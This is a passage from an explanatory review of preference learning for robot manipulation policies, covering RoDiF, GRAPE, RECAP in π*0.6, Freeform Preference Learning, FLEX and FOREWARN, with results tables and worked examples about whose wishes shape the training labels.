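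| Task | Before training | No wrong labels | 20% wrong | 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | 20.3 | 88.0 | 86.0 | 84.0 |
| Pushing blocks | 19.6 | 68.2 | 74.8 | 66.1 |
| Sorting blocks | 22.8 | 38.2 | 33.8 | 32.6 |
| Aligning a box | 81.7 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 86.3 |
| Stacking blocks | 26.1 | 51.7 | 42.9 | 41.1 |

RoDiF raised the average share of runs showing the preferred behaviour from 34% to 67% with clean labels, and to 62% when 30% of the labels were reversed. Plain DPO did about as well on clean labels but fell behind as label errors increased. Results varied greatly by task, however. In block sorting, the policy followed the user's preferred order in only about a third of runs, even with clean labels.

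Training on preferences about how the robot did its tasks did little harm to its success rates. Success at pushing fell from 58% to between 53% and 56%, and success on the other tasks mostly rose slightly. But the robot used camera images only for aligning and stacking, and it was poor at both. It aligned the box in 5% of attempts before the training and in 8% to 12% afterwards, so the test is weak evidence of how preference training affects a visuomotor policy that works.

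For avoiding and pushing, the researchers adjusted γ according to the share of labels they had reversed, which nobody could do for a real user. The other three tasks are more informative about how the method handles reversed labels, because the researchers kept γ at 0.45. Results on those tasks still declined only gradually as the share of reversed labels grew.

The errors were also easier to correct than you might expect from the percentages. In the obstacle task, the program paired each of 20 preferred rollouts with each of 20 rejected ones, then reversed some of the labels on the resulting 400 pairs. With 30% reversed, a preferred rollout is still labeled as better in about 14 of its 20 comparisons, so most of the evidence about each rollout is still correct. A tired user who put one rollout in the wrong group would get all 20 of its comparisons wrong.

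A majority vote can cancel out random errors but not errors that the judges share. If every judge mistakes the false grasp in OpenAI's video for a real one, the majority will vote for it. In an additional test on the pushing task, the robot switched to the rejected behaviour once more than half the labels were wrong, as it would with any method that follows the majority.

### GRAPE: preference training for a VLA

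Preference training reached vision-language-action models with *GRAPE* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), which trained OpenVLA, a seven-billion-parameter model. Like RT-2, OpenVLA outputs actions as a sequence of tokens, so GRAPE can compute their likelihood directly. GRAPE adds up the log-ratios of all the actions in a rollout and applies the DPO loss to the total. The robot then produces new rollouts with the improved policy, and the process repeats.

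GRAPE ranks these rollouts without human raters. A vision-language model divides each task into stages, a vision model locates key points such as the object and the gripper, and a language model writes formulas that assign a cost to each stage. The external score is exp(−C₁ − C₂ − …), where C₁, C₂ and so on are the stage costs. GRAPE combines this score with two other terms, one for whether the task succeeded and one for how likely the rollout is under the policy. It then pairs the best-scoring rollouts with the worst.

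The last term is an odd measure of preferences because it favours whatever the policy already tends to do. In the cup example, it would give a rim grasp a higher score than a handle grasp. But removing it lowered average success in simulation from 43.1% to 38.6%, so it seems to help the policy complete tasks, which is what most of the experiments measured.

In 300 trials on a real arm, GRAPE succeeded 50.3% of the time, compared with 32.3% for ordinary fine-tuning and 39.3% for DPO applied to single actions. Zhang and colleagues report improvements of 51.79% and 58.20%, which are relative changes, not percentage points.

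They also adjusted the cost formulas to favour particular aims. On the real arm, a version trained for safety had collisions in 29.8% of runs, down from 53.3% with ordinary fine-tuning. A version trained for efficiency needed about 126 steps instead of 142, but its collision rate rose to 58.5%. A user who asked for a faster robot would have got one that collided slightly more often, because the ranking put less weight on aims she hadn't mentioned.

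A later paper, *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (Wulff, Tavella and colleagues, 2026), follows the same scheme, taking its preferences from a model that scores how well a robot's description of its next step matches its movement. Machine rankings like these are easy enough to produce after every round of practice, but they can reflect a user's wish only if someone has already turned it into a cost function or a score.

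## Correcting the robot and letting it practise: π*0.6

The operators in the cloth experiments recorded some of their folds by taking over from a partly trained robot. Physical Intelligence used the same kind of help in a much larger training method, RECAP (short for "RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies", where RL is reinforcement learning). RECAP combines demonstrations, an expert's corrections and the robot's own practice. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) used it to train a VLA of the same name to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso.

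### Taking over when the robot errs

Skilled operators seldom drop a sleeve, so their demonstrations contain little about how to pick one up again. When a robot trained on those demonstrations drops one, its camera images no longer resemble the training data, so its next movement is more likely to go wrong too. According to Physical Intelligence's post about the method, *π*0.6* (2025), these compounding errors explain why imitation easily produces a robot that succeeds half the time but very rarely one that succeeds every time.

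If a policy has a 0.5% chance per second of making a slip it can't recover from, it will complete a 200-second fold about 37% of the time (0.995²⁰⁰). Learning to recover from four out of five of these slips would cut the risk to 0.1% per second and raise the success rate to about 82%, even though the robot would slip as often as before.

To teach the robot to recover from mistakes, an expert operator watches it work and takes over by remote control when it makes one. The system records these corrections, which cover states the robot actually reaches because its own policy led to them. The idea goes back to DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011. DAgger runs the learner's policy, has an expert label the resulting states with the right actions, adds those labels to the training data and retrains the policy. RECAP uses the human-gated version, in which the expert decides when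 to take over.

Amin and colleagues don't expect corrections to solve everything. Interrupting the robot is disruptive, the quality of corrections varies, and corrections do little for subtler qualities such as overall speed, which the robot has to improve by practising.

### Scoring each second of practice

If the policy copied its own practice, it would also copy its mistakes. So a person first labels every rollout as a success or a failure, and a computer turns the label into rewards using the same rule for all tasks. Every time step before the last earns a reward of −1. The last step earns 0 if the rollout succeeded and a large penalty if it failed.

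In a successful rollout, the total remaining reward is therefore the negative of the number of steps left. A second network, the value function, learns to predict this total from the camera images and the instruction. A value near zero means the robot will probably finish soon, and a very negative value means it is far from finished or likely to fail.

The advantage of an action measures how much better things went than the value function had predicted:

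A = (rewards over the next N steps) + V(N steps later) − V(now)

where V is the predicted total. Amin and colleagues use N = 50 when they train the robot on a particular task. The arms receive 50 commands a second, so this covers about one second. (They also rescale the values to lie between −1 and 0, but whole steps are easier to follow.)

Suppose V is −3,000 in the middle of a fold, meaning about a minute of work is left. If the robot keeps its usual pace, V is −2,950 a second later, and the advantage is −50 − 2,950 + 3,000 = 0. If it straightens both sleeves in one movement and V rises to −2,850, the advantage is +100, because the robot has saved two seconds. If it crumples the shirt and V drops to −3,600, the advantage is −650.

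This calculation can also trace a failure to its cause. In the company's example, a robot grasps the portafilter of an espresso machine (the handled basket for the ground coffee) at the wrong angle and later struggles to insert it. If the value function has learned to recognise a bad grasp, V falls when the robot makes the grasp, so the grasp receives the negative advantage.

### Training on good and bad actions

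Many reinforcement learning methods would now raise the probability of actions with a high advantage. They face the same obstacle as DPO did with diffusion policies, because the model generates its movements by a related process. RECAP instead continues to train the policy by imitation. The policy learns from all the data, good and bad, with each example labelled "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" in the prompt. When the robot is in use, the prompt always contains "Advantage: positive", so the policy reproduces the kind of action that had gone well.

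An action counts as positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold. The researchers usually set this threshold so that about 40% of the practice data counted as positive. Operators' corrections always count as positive, whatever the value function predicts.

The cup policy from earlier, which uses the handle 40% of the time, shows the effect. Suppose 90% of its handle grasps and 10% of its rim grasps receive the positive label. By Bayes' rule, the share of handle grasps among the positive examples is

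0.4 × 0.9 / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1) ≈ 0.86

so a policy with the positive prompt would use the handle 86% of the time. More generally, the new policy is proportional to

π_ref(a) × (π_ref(a | positive) / π_ref(a))^β.

Setting β = 1 gives the policy with the positive prompt, while β = 2 would make the robot use the handle 98% of the time. The calculation also requires a prediction without a label, so training leaves the label out of 30% of the examples. Amin and colleagues used β = 1 by default because high values can make the robot's movements too aggressive.

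After training, the robot practises with the improved policy, and the process repeats. Each round of training starts from the original pretrained model, which keeps errors from building up over the rounds.

### Espresso, boxes and laundry

The researchers tested the method on a robot with two arms and three cameras. An attempt succeeded only if the robot finished within a time limit.

| Task | Time limit | Attempts without help | Attempts with corrections |
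|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 200 s | 300 in each of two rounds | none |
| Diverse laundry | 500 s | 450 | 287 |
| Double espresso | 200 s | 414 | 429 |
| Box assembly | 600 s | 600 in each of two rounds | 360 in each of two rounds |

On the hardest tasks, diverse laundry and espresso, practice and corrections more than doubled throughput (successful completions per hour) and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with the same model fine-tuned on demonstrations alone. Success rates reached at least 90% on every task except diverse laundry, where the researchers measured performance on button-up shirts, one of the most difficult of the 11 kinds of item.

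On the easier laundry task, the robot already succeeded most of the time, so two rounds of practice mainly made it faster, raising throughput by 50%. Box assembly got slower after the first round, but throughput doubled in the second. The robot also made espresso for 13 hours straight, folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours, and assembled 59 boxes for a chocolate factory.

All these figures come from the company. According to the peer-reviewed version, *π*0.6* by Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026), the researchers evaluated each policy in the same setting where they had collected its practice data. The results therefore show that a robot can become reliable at a particular job in a particular place.

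How much the corrections contributed is less clear. A version trained without the autonomous practice did worse on T-shirts and shorts. But the researchers had collected no corrections for that task, so the test apparently compares practice with demonstrations. They report that whether corrections or practice help more depends on the task, and that using both generally works best.

### A collar that must face up

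In another test, the researchers tried to remove one unwanted way of folding a shirt. They laid a single orange T-shirt flat on the table in a position from which the robot, trained on demonstrations, often folded it with the collar facing down. They then tightened the definition of success to require a fold within 200 seconds with the collar centred and facing up, so a neat fold with the collar down now counted as a failure.

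After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. Under the new label, a collar facing down was a failure, so the value function learned to predict the failure penalty for movements that led to one. Those movements therefore received negative advantages, and the positive prompt steered the policy away from them.

This is the paper's most convincing evidence that RECAP could teach a preference. The 97% means the robot can have reverted to the unwanted fold in at most 3% of attempts, a limit that the cloth-folding scores of Moletta and colleagues don't provide. The robot also remained fast, so it didn't satisfy the stricter rule by working very slowly.

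The paper gives conflicting accounts of how the robot learned this. According to the main text, training used no corrections or additional demonstrations, and the reviewed version repeats that the robot learned entirely from its own attempts. But an appendix to the 2025 version lists about 1,000 autonomous episodes and 658 correction episodes for the same test. If the final policy learned from those corrections, operators had shown the robot what to do hundreds of times, and the result would be much weaker evidence that changing the label is enough.

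The test also used only one shirt and one starting position, so it doesn't show whether the robot would keep the collar up on a different shirt pulled from a basket. The preference was visible in the finished fold, and the policy could already satisfy it some of the time. Amin and colleagues rely on randomness in the policy and on human corrections to discover new behaviour. If a robot never folded a shirt in the preferred way by itself, stricter labels would only mark more attempts as failures.

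The π*0.6 paper describes the amount of data as relatively small, which is true for training a large VLA, but it is a huge amount for a household to collect. At up to 200 seconds each, 1,200 attempts take up to 67 hours of robot time, and somebody has to lay out the shirt before each attempt and label the result afterwards. A family that washed 20 shirts a week would need 60 weeks to provide that many labels.

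### Whose wishes enter the label

For each task, human raters check several criteria, such as the quality of a fold or whether a box is damaged, and the researchers combine their ratings into one success label. The person who will wear a folded shirt has no part in this, so her preference affects training only if somebody includes it in the criteria.

Leaving the preference out of the success label can train the robot against it. Suppose again that a rim grasp takes 50 steps and a handle grasp 80, and that the robot uses the rim 60% of the time. If both count as success, the value before the grasp is 0.6 × (−50) + 0.4 × (−80) = −62. The rim grasp then has an advantage of +12 and the handle grasp −18, so training makes the handle grasp rarer. If the label requires the handle and failure carries a 200-point penalty, the value becomes −182. The advantages are then −68 for the rim and +102 for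 the handle, so training makes the handle grasp more common.

The real experiments also favoured speed. For T-shirts and shorts, demonstrations had produced a reliable but slow policy, so the researchers raised the threshold until only about 10% of the data counted as positive. Most of the remaining 90% must have come from successful attempts. If a user preferred slow, careful folding, training would probably have treated much of that behaviour as bad.

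Corrections may also be a limited way for her to express such a wish. RECAP gets them from expert operators, who know how to control two arms remotely and step in to fix mistakes, not from a user who takes over whenever the robot does something she dislikes. The operators also bring their own habits, and RECAP gives all of these the positive label. If the user did take over as the robot reached for the rim, RECAP would label her movement as good but wouldn't automatically label the robot's reach as bad. That label would depend on the value function, which predicts only success and speed.

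There is still a good case for working on reliability first, because a user gains little from a robot that aims for the handle and then drops the cup. Once a robot works reliably, the collar test suggests developers can tighten the criteria without changing the algorithm. Labelling is also easier than demonstrating, because a person only has to recognise a badly folded shirt.

This argument is strongest in a factory, where one customer can write down what counts as a good box and the robot will make thousands of them. In a home, the user may have dozens of preferences and no written criteria. Users also can't express a mild preference with a yes-or-no label, because a collar facing the wrong way counts as just as bad as a shirt on the floor. Each round of training took an average of about 200 hours on an H100 (a high-end AI chip), which would be expensive to repeat for every household. A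 learned visual reward could replace some of the human labels, though it would add errors of its own. Guidance at run time could avoid retraining, but only if the earlier training for speed had left the robot with enough different ways to do the task.

### After π*0.6

Physical Intelligence has since worked on making practice less demanding and reducing the need for separate models. In March 2026, it announced a method for reinforcement learning during operation that improves throughput on precise tasks with a few hours of data. The announcement concerns speed and precision, but if the method also worked for preferences, it would remove much of the burden seen in the collar test.

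π0.7, the model that Ai and colleagues describe, came a month later. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, the company reports that this single model matches the separately trained π*0.6 versions on laundry, espresso and boxes. Its training data include tags for the quality and speed of each recording, so slow or failed attempts can still be useful. These tags usefully extend RECAP's positive and negative labels, because tagging speed separately could in principle let a user ask for slow folding without also asking for bad folding.

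Outsiders can't easily check these claims. Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026) points out that robotics has no widely accepted standard benchmarks and that the company compared π0.7 with its own earlier models.

Results from customers also concern reliability. Physical Intelligence reported in February that adding data from the robot maker Weave to the pretraining of π0.6 reduced missed grasps by 42% and human interventions by 50% per load of laundry. A robot could still fold everything in a way the owner dislikes without adding to the intervention count, as long as nobody stops it.

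Since October, outside developers have been able to adapt Physical Intelligence's latest models. The company's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes how they upload demonstrations, fine-tune a model, test it on their robots and use the failures to decide what to record next. The business deploying the robot therefore decides what counts as a failure. It is closer to the user than a laboratory is, but it may still not ask her what she considers a failure. The commercial evidence is also at an early stage. Dina (2026), in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*, cites a Bloomberg report that the company had no revenue as of late October.

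Spoken correction may be the most practical kind for a person at home. Exame reports that π0.7 successfully used an air fryer in 5% of attempts without instructions and in 95% with human guidance, which had to be given step by step.

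## Saying what is wanted in words: Freeform Preference Learning and FLEX

A choice between two videos records which attempt a user liked better, but not why. Suppose a robot arm puts toast on a plate with its bare gripper in one video, and uses a spatula but drops the toast in the other. The user might pick either, and the reward model can't infer from that choice whether she cared more about hygiene or about the toast reaching the plate. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan et al., 2026) lets people name the aspects they care about and compare the videos on each one separately.

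### A separate comparison for each aspect

In Freeform Preference Learning (FPL), an annotator watches two complete rollouts side by side. She writes down aspects such as speed, hygiene or carefulness, and for each one she picks the better rollout or calls a tie. The researchers exclude ties from training. For some tasks, they wrote the list of aspects themselves.

Suppose ten people compare the two toast videos, and five prefer each one. A reward model trained on these overall choices fits them best by giving both videos the same score, so it learns nothing about bare grippers or dropped toast. If the researchers asked about each aspect separately, all ten people would probably agree that the spatula was more hygienic and that the gripper was better at getting the toast onto the plate.

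The reward model is a Bradley-Terry model with one extra input, the text l that names the aspect:

P(rollout 1 over rollout 2 | l) = σ( r(rollout 1, l) − r(rollout 2, l) ).

A single network scores every aspect, because its input includes a text question naming the aspect to score, such as "hygiene" or "speed". The network starts as Qwen 3.5 VL, a vision-language model with four billion parameters that already relates words like "speed", "fast" and "efficient". A judgement that one annotator files under "fast" can therefore improve the scores for "speed".

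The network scores each moment using all the images it has received so far, and r is the sum of these scores. Unlike RAPL's transport distance, it can therefore account for the order and speed of events. But it reads only one image in every 10 to 60, depending on the task, so it could miss a brief jerk of the arm.

### Asking the policy for high scores

Torne and colleagues then fine-tune the VLA π0.5 to imitate all the rollouts, good and bad, with their scores written in the prompt. RECAP does something similar with positive and negative labels, but FPL gives a number for every aspect, measured in standard deviations from the average. A training prompt for toast might include "speed: 0.5" and "hygiene: -2.1" for a rollout slightly faster than average but far less hygienic. When people use the robot, they set the numbers to the values they want. The robot can also collect new rollouts, which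 people compare before the next round of training.

A user who wants slow, careful folding could ask for a low speed score and a high alignment score without retraining, as long as the data contain both kinds of behaviour. Averaging all the aspects into one reward would remove that option.

But she can choose only among the aspects in the policy's prompt. Annotators used 41 labels for the toast task, and the policy was trained on five aspects. Many of the 41 were synonyms, but a concern that only one person raised could easily disappear when the researchers shortened the list. If the user thinks of a new aspect, the reward model may be able to score it, but the policy needs more training before it can respond to it. Torne and colleagues name the fixed list as a limitation.

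### Toast, shorts and table settings

The researchers tested FPL on a real Franka arm with two cameras. The arm had to set a table, plate toast, fold shorts in three steps, and put a cube into whichever of three bowls the researchers chose. They ran each method 20 times per task. The table gives the success rates.

| Method | Table | Toast | Shorts | Cube | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
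| Behaviour cloning plus successful rollouts | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Overall preferences, same number of video pairs | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Overall preferences, more video pairs | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| FPL | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

The paper's headline improvement of 38 percentage points is the difference between FPL's average of 0.75 and the best alternative's 0.37. The cube task widens this gap because the other methods had no score through which anyone could request a particular bowl, so they chose the right one about as often as chance would predict. An ordinary VLA might have chosen correctly if its instruction had included the bowl's colour. Without the cube task, FPL averages 0.73 and the best alternative 0.40, which is still a large difference.

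The toast results are the clearest evidence that comparing aspects separately helps. Annotators gave about 1,500 overall judgements for one of the baselines, roughly as many as FPL received across all its aspects. The resulting policy succeeded in about two of 20 attempts, while FPL succeeded in 14. The number of labels therefore can't explain the difference. On the shorts, FPL's lead of 11 successes to six could be due to chance.

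It is less certain how much letting annotators choose their own words contributed. According to the appendix, annotators wrote their own aspects only for the toast task, and the researchers preset them for the other three. Elsewhere, however, the paper describes annotators on the shorts task choosing new criteria as the robot improved, moving from whether each fold happened to wrinkles and alignment. If the appendix is right, most of the results support judging several aspects separately but don't test whether it helps to let annotators name them.

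The real-robot tests also left out RECAP's approach, which Torne and colleagues compared with FPL only in simulation and in simplified form. The simulated robot had to put two objects into the right boxes in the right order without dropping them. FPL succeeded 84% of the time, policies trained on overall preferences 79%, and the simplified version of RECAP 17%. With three training runs per method, the gap between FPL and overall preferences is too small to tell which is better.

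Another simulation tested whether the policy could combine aspects in a new way. The demonstrations showed a robot placing a nut on the left peg both quickly and slowly, but on the right peg only slowly. When high scores were requested for both speed and the right peg, FPL placed the nut there in about 253 time steps, while the other methods took 334 to 406. This looks much better than the LIBERO-PeRM result, in which a policy satisfied two separately learned preferences together in only a quarter of runs. But the simulated policies received exact positions instead of images, and numbers instead of words, so they didn't have to connect a phrase with anything visible.

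Writing several labels for one pair of videos takes less time per label, because the annotator watches the videos only once. Each label took a little over half as long as an overall preference. Annotators wrote about five labels per pair, so each pair took roughly 2.7 times as long as it would with a single overall preference, and the toast task used 295 pairs. A household could not be expected to label that many, though a company could do so for a common chore.

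### FLEX: one sentence and a language model

FPL needs hundreds of comparisons because the robot has to learn what "hygiene" looks like when it plates toast. FLEX, the Flexible Feature Editing Pipeline, aims to need only a sentence at a time. Andreea Bobu's group at MIT developed it with Ilia Sucholutsky of New York University and described it in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), a paper for the Conference on Robot Learning. *AI-assisted learning platform helps robots reason beyond literal commands* (Chu, 2026) is MIT's own account of the work. A simulated arm carries coffee across a cluttered table, and a user types that it must not spill on the laptop. The arm changes its path to avoid both the laptop and a nearby phone, which the user hadn't mentioned.

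Like Abbeel and Ng, the researchers assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features. Demonstrations set the weights, while the user's words change the list of features. As in *Masked IRL*, the words settle what a demonstration leaves ambiguous. FLEX makes up to three changes to the list, all with the language model GPT-4o:

- Add: if the present features don't account for the sentence, GPT-4o names a new one, such as distance to the laptop, and writes a short program to compute it.
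- Generalise: GPT-4o describes the intention behind the sentence, then replaces features with broader ones that fit it, such as distance to electronic devices.
- Mask: for each feature, GPT-4o decides whether the reward still needs it, and FLEX deletes the ones it doesn't.

The robot then estimates the weights with Ziebart and colleagues' formula and plans a path. According to OKDIARIO's *Le pidieron a un brazo robótico virtual que no derramara el café*, the whole process takes about five seconds.

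In the last step, according to the researchers' paper, GPT-4o deletes features it classifies as irrelevant. The same article reports instead that computer vision checks the scene and deletes objects that are no longer there, but no camera is involved. GPT-4o receives the scene as text listing each object's position and properties, such as the laptop being rectangular, metal and electronic. FLEX therefore learns nothing from images, and a motion planner moves the arm, not a visuomotor policy. In a home, a vision system would have to supply the list, and the arm wouldn't avoid a phone that the system had missed. FPL's real-robot version, by contrast, learns from images what each aspect looks like, with help from the vision-language model's earlier training on words and pictures.

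### How well the edits worked

The first tests used a simulated nine-by-nine grid. In one version, a robot had to reach its goal without going near a hot stove or kettle, while a fridge was irrelevant. Scores run from 0 for the worst possible path to 1 for the best. When the task required all three kinds of edit, FLEX scored 0.99. A method that only adds features scored 0.69, and one that starts with a long list and only deletes from it scored 0.83. GPT-4o scored 0.78 when it had to produce the whole new list from a single prompt, so dividing the work into steps evidently helped.

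In a separate check of 105 trials per operation, adding went wrong 8.6% of the time, generalising 5.7% and masking 3.8%. If these errors were independent, about one correction in six would contain at least one error. The high scores suggest that many such errors do little harm, possibly because the demonstrations can give an unnecessary feature a weight near zero. The demonstrations can't, however, restore a feature that FLEX has deleted.

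The researchers then simulated a Franka arm with three loads. It had to keep coffee away from electronics, a lit candle away from flammable things, and a bowling ball away from fragile ones. Each test had five corrections, and the objects on the table changed between them. In the coffee sequence, the user first mistakenly asks the arm to stay near a bowl, and later tells it to ignore the bowl. At one point the phone lies next to the laptop, so a robot that avoids only laptops appears to protect both until somebody removes the laptop. FLEX learned the full preference after one or two corrections and kept its high scores, whereas the other methods got worse as irrelevant features accumulated.

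Twelve people, five of them with little or no experience of robots, also tried FLEX and two of the alternatives. They typed corrections while watching a simulated arm, because some of the alternatives produced movements too erratic to run safely on a real one. They rated each method on task performance, understanding what they meant, and avoiding unwanted side effects. FLEX scored significantly higher on all three than the method that only adds features, but its advantage over the method that only deletes them was significant only for understanding. In a separate test, the researchers combined the participants' sentences with experts' demonstrations on a physical arm, and FLEX again learned the intended reward by the end of the sequence.

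However, the researchers assigned each preference instead of asking participants for their own, and showed them the desired path next to the robot's current one. The study therefore tested how well people could convey a known goal in their own words.

### When the class is too wide or too narrow

Generalising saves the user from listing every gadget she owns, but "don't spill on my laptop" doesn't determine what else the robot should avoid. She may be worried about everything that liquid can ruin, including her passport and a library book, which "electronics" would leave out. Or she may care only about the laptop, because it holds her work, and not mind if coffee passes over other electronics, such as an old calculator.

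Even the researchers' own answers for the grid tests vary in this way. For the same sentence, a warning not to get burned on the stove, the correct feature covers only the stove in one scenario and all heat sources in another. FLEX scored 1.00 in both, so the ambiguity did not lower its score there, but a robot in a home would have no such answers to train towards.

The list of properties restricts the choice further, because FLEX generalises only with properties in the scene description. In the coffee scene, the laptop and the phone are both metal and electronic, so "metal objects" would produce the same path there but would later send the arm round a spoon. GPT-4o can rule this out because its training data includes a great deal about liquids and electronics. But if no listed property covers both laptops and passports, FLEX can't form the class the user has in mind.

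If FLEX chooses too broad a class, more demonstrations may not correct it. For example, once FLEX has replaced "laptop" with "electronics", a single weight applies to every device. A user can demonstrate steering around the laptop but passing over the calculator, but no value of that weight can represent the difference.

The sample program that FLEX gives GPT-4o has a similar weakness. It measures how far the arm intrudes within 40 cm of each matching object, then averages over the objects. If the arm passes 10 cm from a laptop, the intrusion is 30 cm. Adding a phone and a calculator at the far end of the table lowers the average to 10 cm, so the penalty for passing near the laptop would drop by two thirds if the weight stayed the same.

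A class that is too wide makes the robot take a few extra detours, which the user might notice, but she may not notice that a class is too narrow until the robot spills coffee on something the class leaves out, such as her passport. The robot could ask whether she means all electronics or everything that can get wet, much as Merker and colleagues' robot names features to the user. FLEX instead changes the list without asking her to confirm it.

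*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* acknowledges that FLEX fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences. FLEX also does not use words about degree. If the user asks the arm to stay even further from the laptop, FLEX already has the right feature, and only a new demonstration can change that feature's weight.

### Rules for every robot

The FLEX tests use only preferences that most people share. Few would object to keeping a candle away from tissues, or to keeping a bowling ball away from all fragile objects after a warning about one cup, an example from Infobae's *El MIT desarrolló un sistema que permite a los robots entender* (2026). A manufacturer could write such rules once for every robot, without user input.

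*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Google DeepMind, 2025) uses AI models to write robot constitutions, which are lists of rules that guide the AI model controlling a robot. The models examine undesirable situations, write rules against them and summarise the results, rather than starting from a few abstract laws as Isaac Asimov did in his stories. Another automated step then amends the rules, usually making them more general. To test the rules, the researchers built the ASIMOV benchmark, in which models judge what would be safe or undesirable for a robot to do. The amendments improved models' agreement with the benchmark's answers, for both generated and human-written constitutions.

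*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduced the next version, ASIMOV-2.0, which draws on injury reports from about 100 American hospitals and on safety constraints inspired by industrial robot standards. Some questions describe a danger in words, others show it in generated videos, and others use images to test whether a model respects physical limits. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots in use, models did worse with video than with text, and none reasoned adequately about the limits of a particular robot's body. Smaller models that can run on the robot also scored lower than large ones in the cloud. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) reports that its newer reasoning model recognises risks better than the previous one.

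The gap between text and video also matters for FLEX, because its tests gave GPT-4o an accurate written description of the table. A model that can predict that spilled coffee would ruin a phone may still fail to recognise the phone under a newspaper.

General rules and individual wishes also cover different things. A constitution can forbid pointing a knife at a guest, but there is no reason for it to specify where the small plate goes. In Torne and colleagues' table-setting task, the plate's position determined how formal the setting was, and a user could reasonably want either a formal or an informal one. FPL can learn such a preference because it learns what "formal" means from people's comparisons. FLEX also aims to serve individual users, but it fills in what they leave unsaid with assumptions most people share, so it works best where a general rule would often have been enough.

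Neither group tested a request that conflicts with a general rule, such as an instruction to bring the bread knife quickly when the shortest path passes a guest's face. A high speed score in FPL's prompt would favour the fast route unless the prompt also gave a high score to another aspect, such as the guest's safety.

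## Choosing among the robot's own plans at run time: FOREWARN

Freeform Preference Learning requires retraining before a user can ask the policy for speed or hygiene. Policy steering leaves the policy unchanged. The policy proposes several plans, a computer predicts the outcome of each, and the robot carries out the one that best fits the user's wish.

### What selection can and cannot do

Imitation leaves a policy with a mixture of habits, and steering picks from that mixture. If a₁, …, a_K are the plans the robot has drawn, the robot should carry out

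a* = the aᵢ with the highest E[ R(o; ℓ) | aᵢ ]

where o is the series of camera images that would follow, ℓ is the user's request in words, and R measures how well those images fit the request. The formula splits the work into predicting o and judging it.

Suppose the policy proposes the right grasp 20% of the time. Six independent plans then include it at least once with probability 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 0.74. If a judge picks it out in 80% of those cases, the robot chooses the right grasp 59% of the time, about three times as often as with a single plan. Selection can't help if the policy never proposes the right grasp.

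If the robot rarely generates right plans, generating more plans can compensate only if the judge is very accurate. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right plans and 10% of wrong ones. If 20% of the robot's plans are right, 69% of the accepted plans are right, but if only 2% are right, that share falls to 16%. Generating more plans doesn't change these percentages.

### Why a judge needs predictions

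A vision-language model (VLM) can relate a request such as "serve the water to a guest" to keeping fingers out of the cup, so it seems well suited to evaluating a robot's plans. But it is poorly prepared to predict what a plan will do, because a plan is a long list of gripper positions and rotations, and the text and pictures VLMs are trained on contain almost no such data. In *From Foresight to Forethought*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2025) therefore use a separate network to predict each plan's outcome. Their system, FOREWARN, works in four steps.

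1. The robot draws 100 plans from a diffusion policy, and a computer groups them into six clusters of similar movements. The average of each cluster becomes a candidate. The six candidates are therefore not six independent draws, and a habit that appears in 20 of the 100 plans will probably get a cluster of its own.
2. A world model, which is a network that predicts how a scene changes when the robot acts, takes the current camera images and a candidate plan. It predicts a series of latent states, short lists of numbers that summarise the scene at successive moments.
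3. A VLM turns each series into a sentence, such as "the robot grasps the cup by the handle".
4. The same VLM reads the six sentences and the user's request, and picks the best plan as in a multiple-choice test.

The researchers trained each task's world model on recordings of the arm from 100 demonstrations and 250 runs of the policy. The runs included failures, since a model trained only on good grasps could hardly predict a bad one. For the third step, they took Llama 3.2, a VLM with 11 billion parameters, and replaced its image encoder with the world model. They added a layer that converts latent states into input the language part can process. People then wrote descriptions of recorded movements, and the researchers trained the new layer and a small set of added weights until the VLM produced matching sentences.

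Wu and colleagues checked how often the descriptions matched what the arm had done. The table gives the percentage that matched.

| Input to the VLM | Cup | Bag of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted latent states (FOREWARN) | 87 | 75 |
| Latent states from the real outcome | 92 | 77 |
| Motor commands and current image, with fine-tuning | 37 | 36 |
| Predicted images, GPT-4o without fine-tuning | 36 | 33 |
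| Real images of the outcome, GPT-4o without fine-tuning | 61 | 43 |

Fine-tuning on the same descriptions helped little when the VLM had to work from motor commands, so the prediction step matters. Even with real images of the finished movement, GPT-4o often described a grip on the edge of the bag when the gripper was squeezing the middle. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may not need fine-tuning.

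FOREWARN also simplifies the formula by using only the most likely outcome of each plan instead of the average over possible outcomes. It could therefore rate a handle grasp that would knock the cup over three times in ten as highly as one that never would.

### The same plans, a different request

Wu and colleagues tested FOREWARN on a real Franka arm with the cup, bag and fork tasks that Tian and colleagues had used for RAPL. The demonstrations for each task were split evenly between different ways of doing it. For example, the cup task had 50 rim grasps and 50 handle grasps. A trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the task in the way the user wanted.

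The researchers then changed the requests without retraining anything. The cup's handle was now covered in oil, so the robot should grip the rim. The bag should be as stable as possible, which meant squeezing the middle, and the grip on the fork should have the largest possible contact area, which meant holding the tines. The table shows the share of successful trials.

| Method | Cup | Bag | Fork | Cup, new request | Bag, new request | Fork, new request |
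|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy without steering | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| FOREWARN | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
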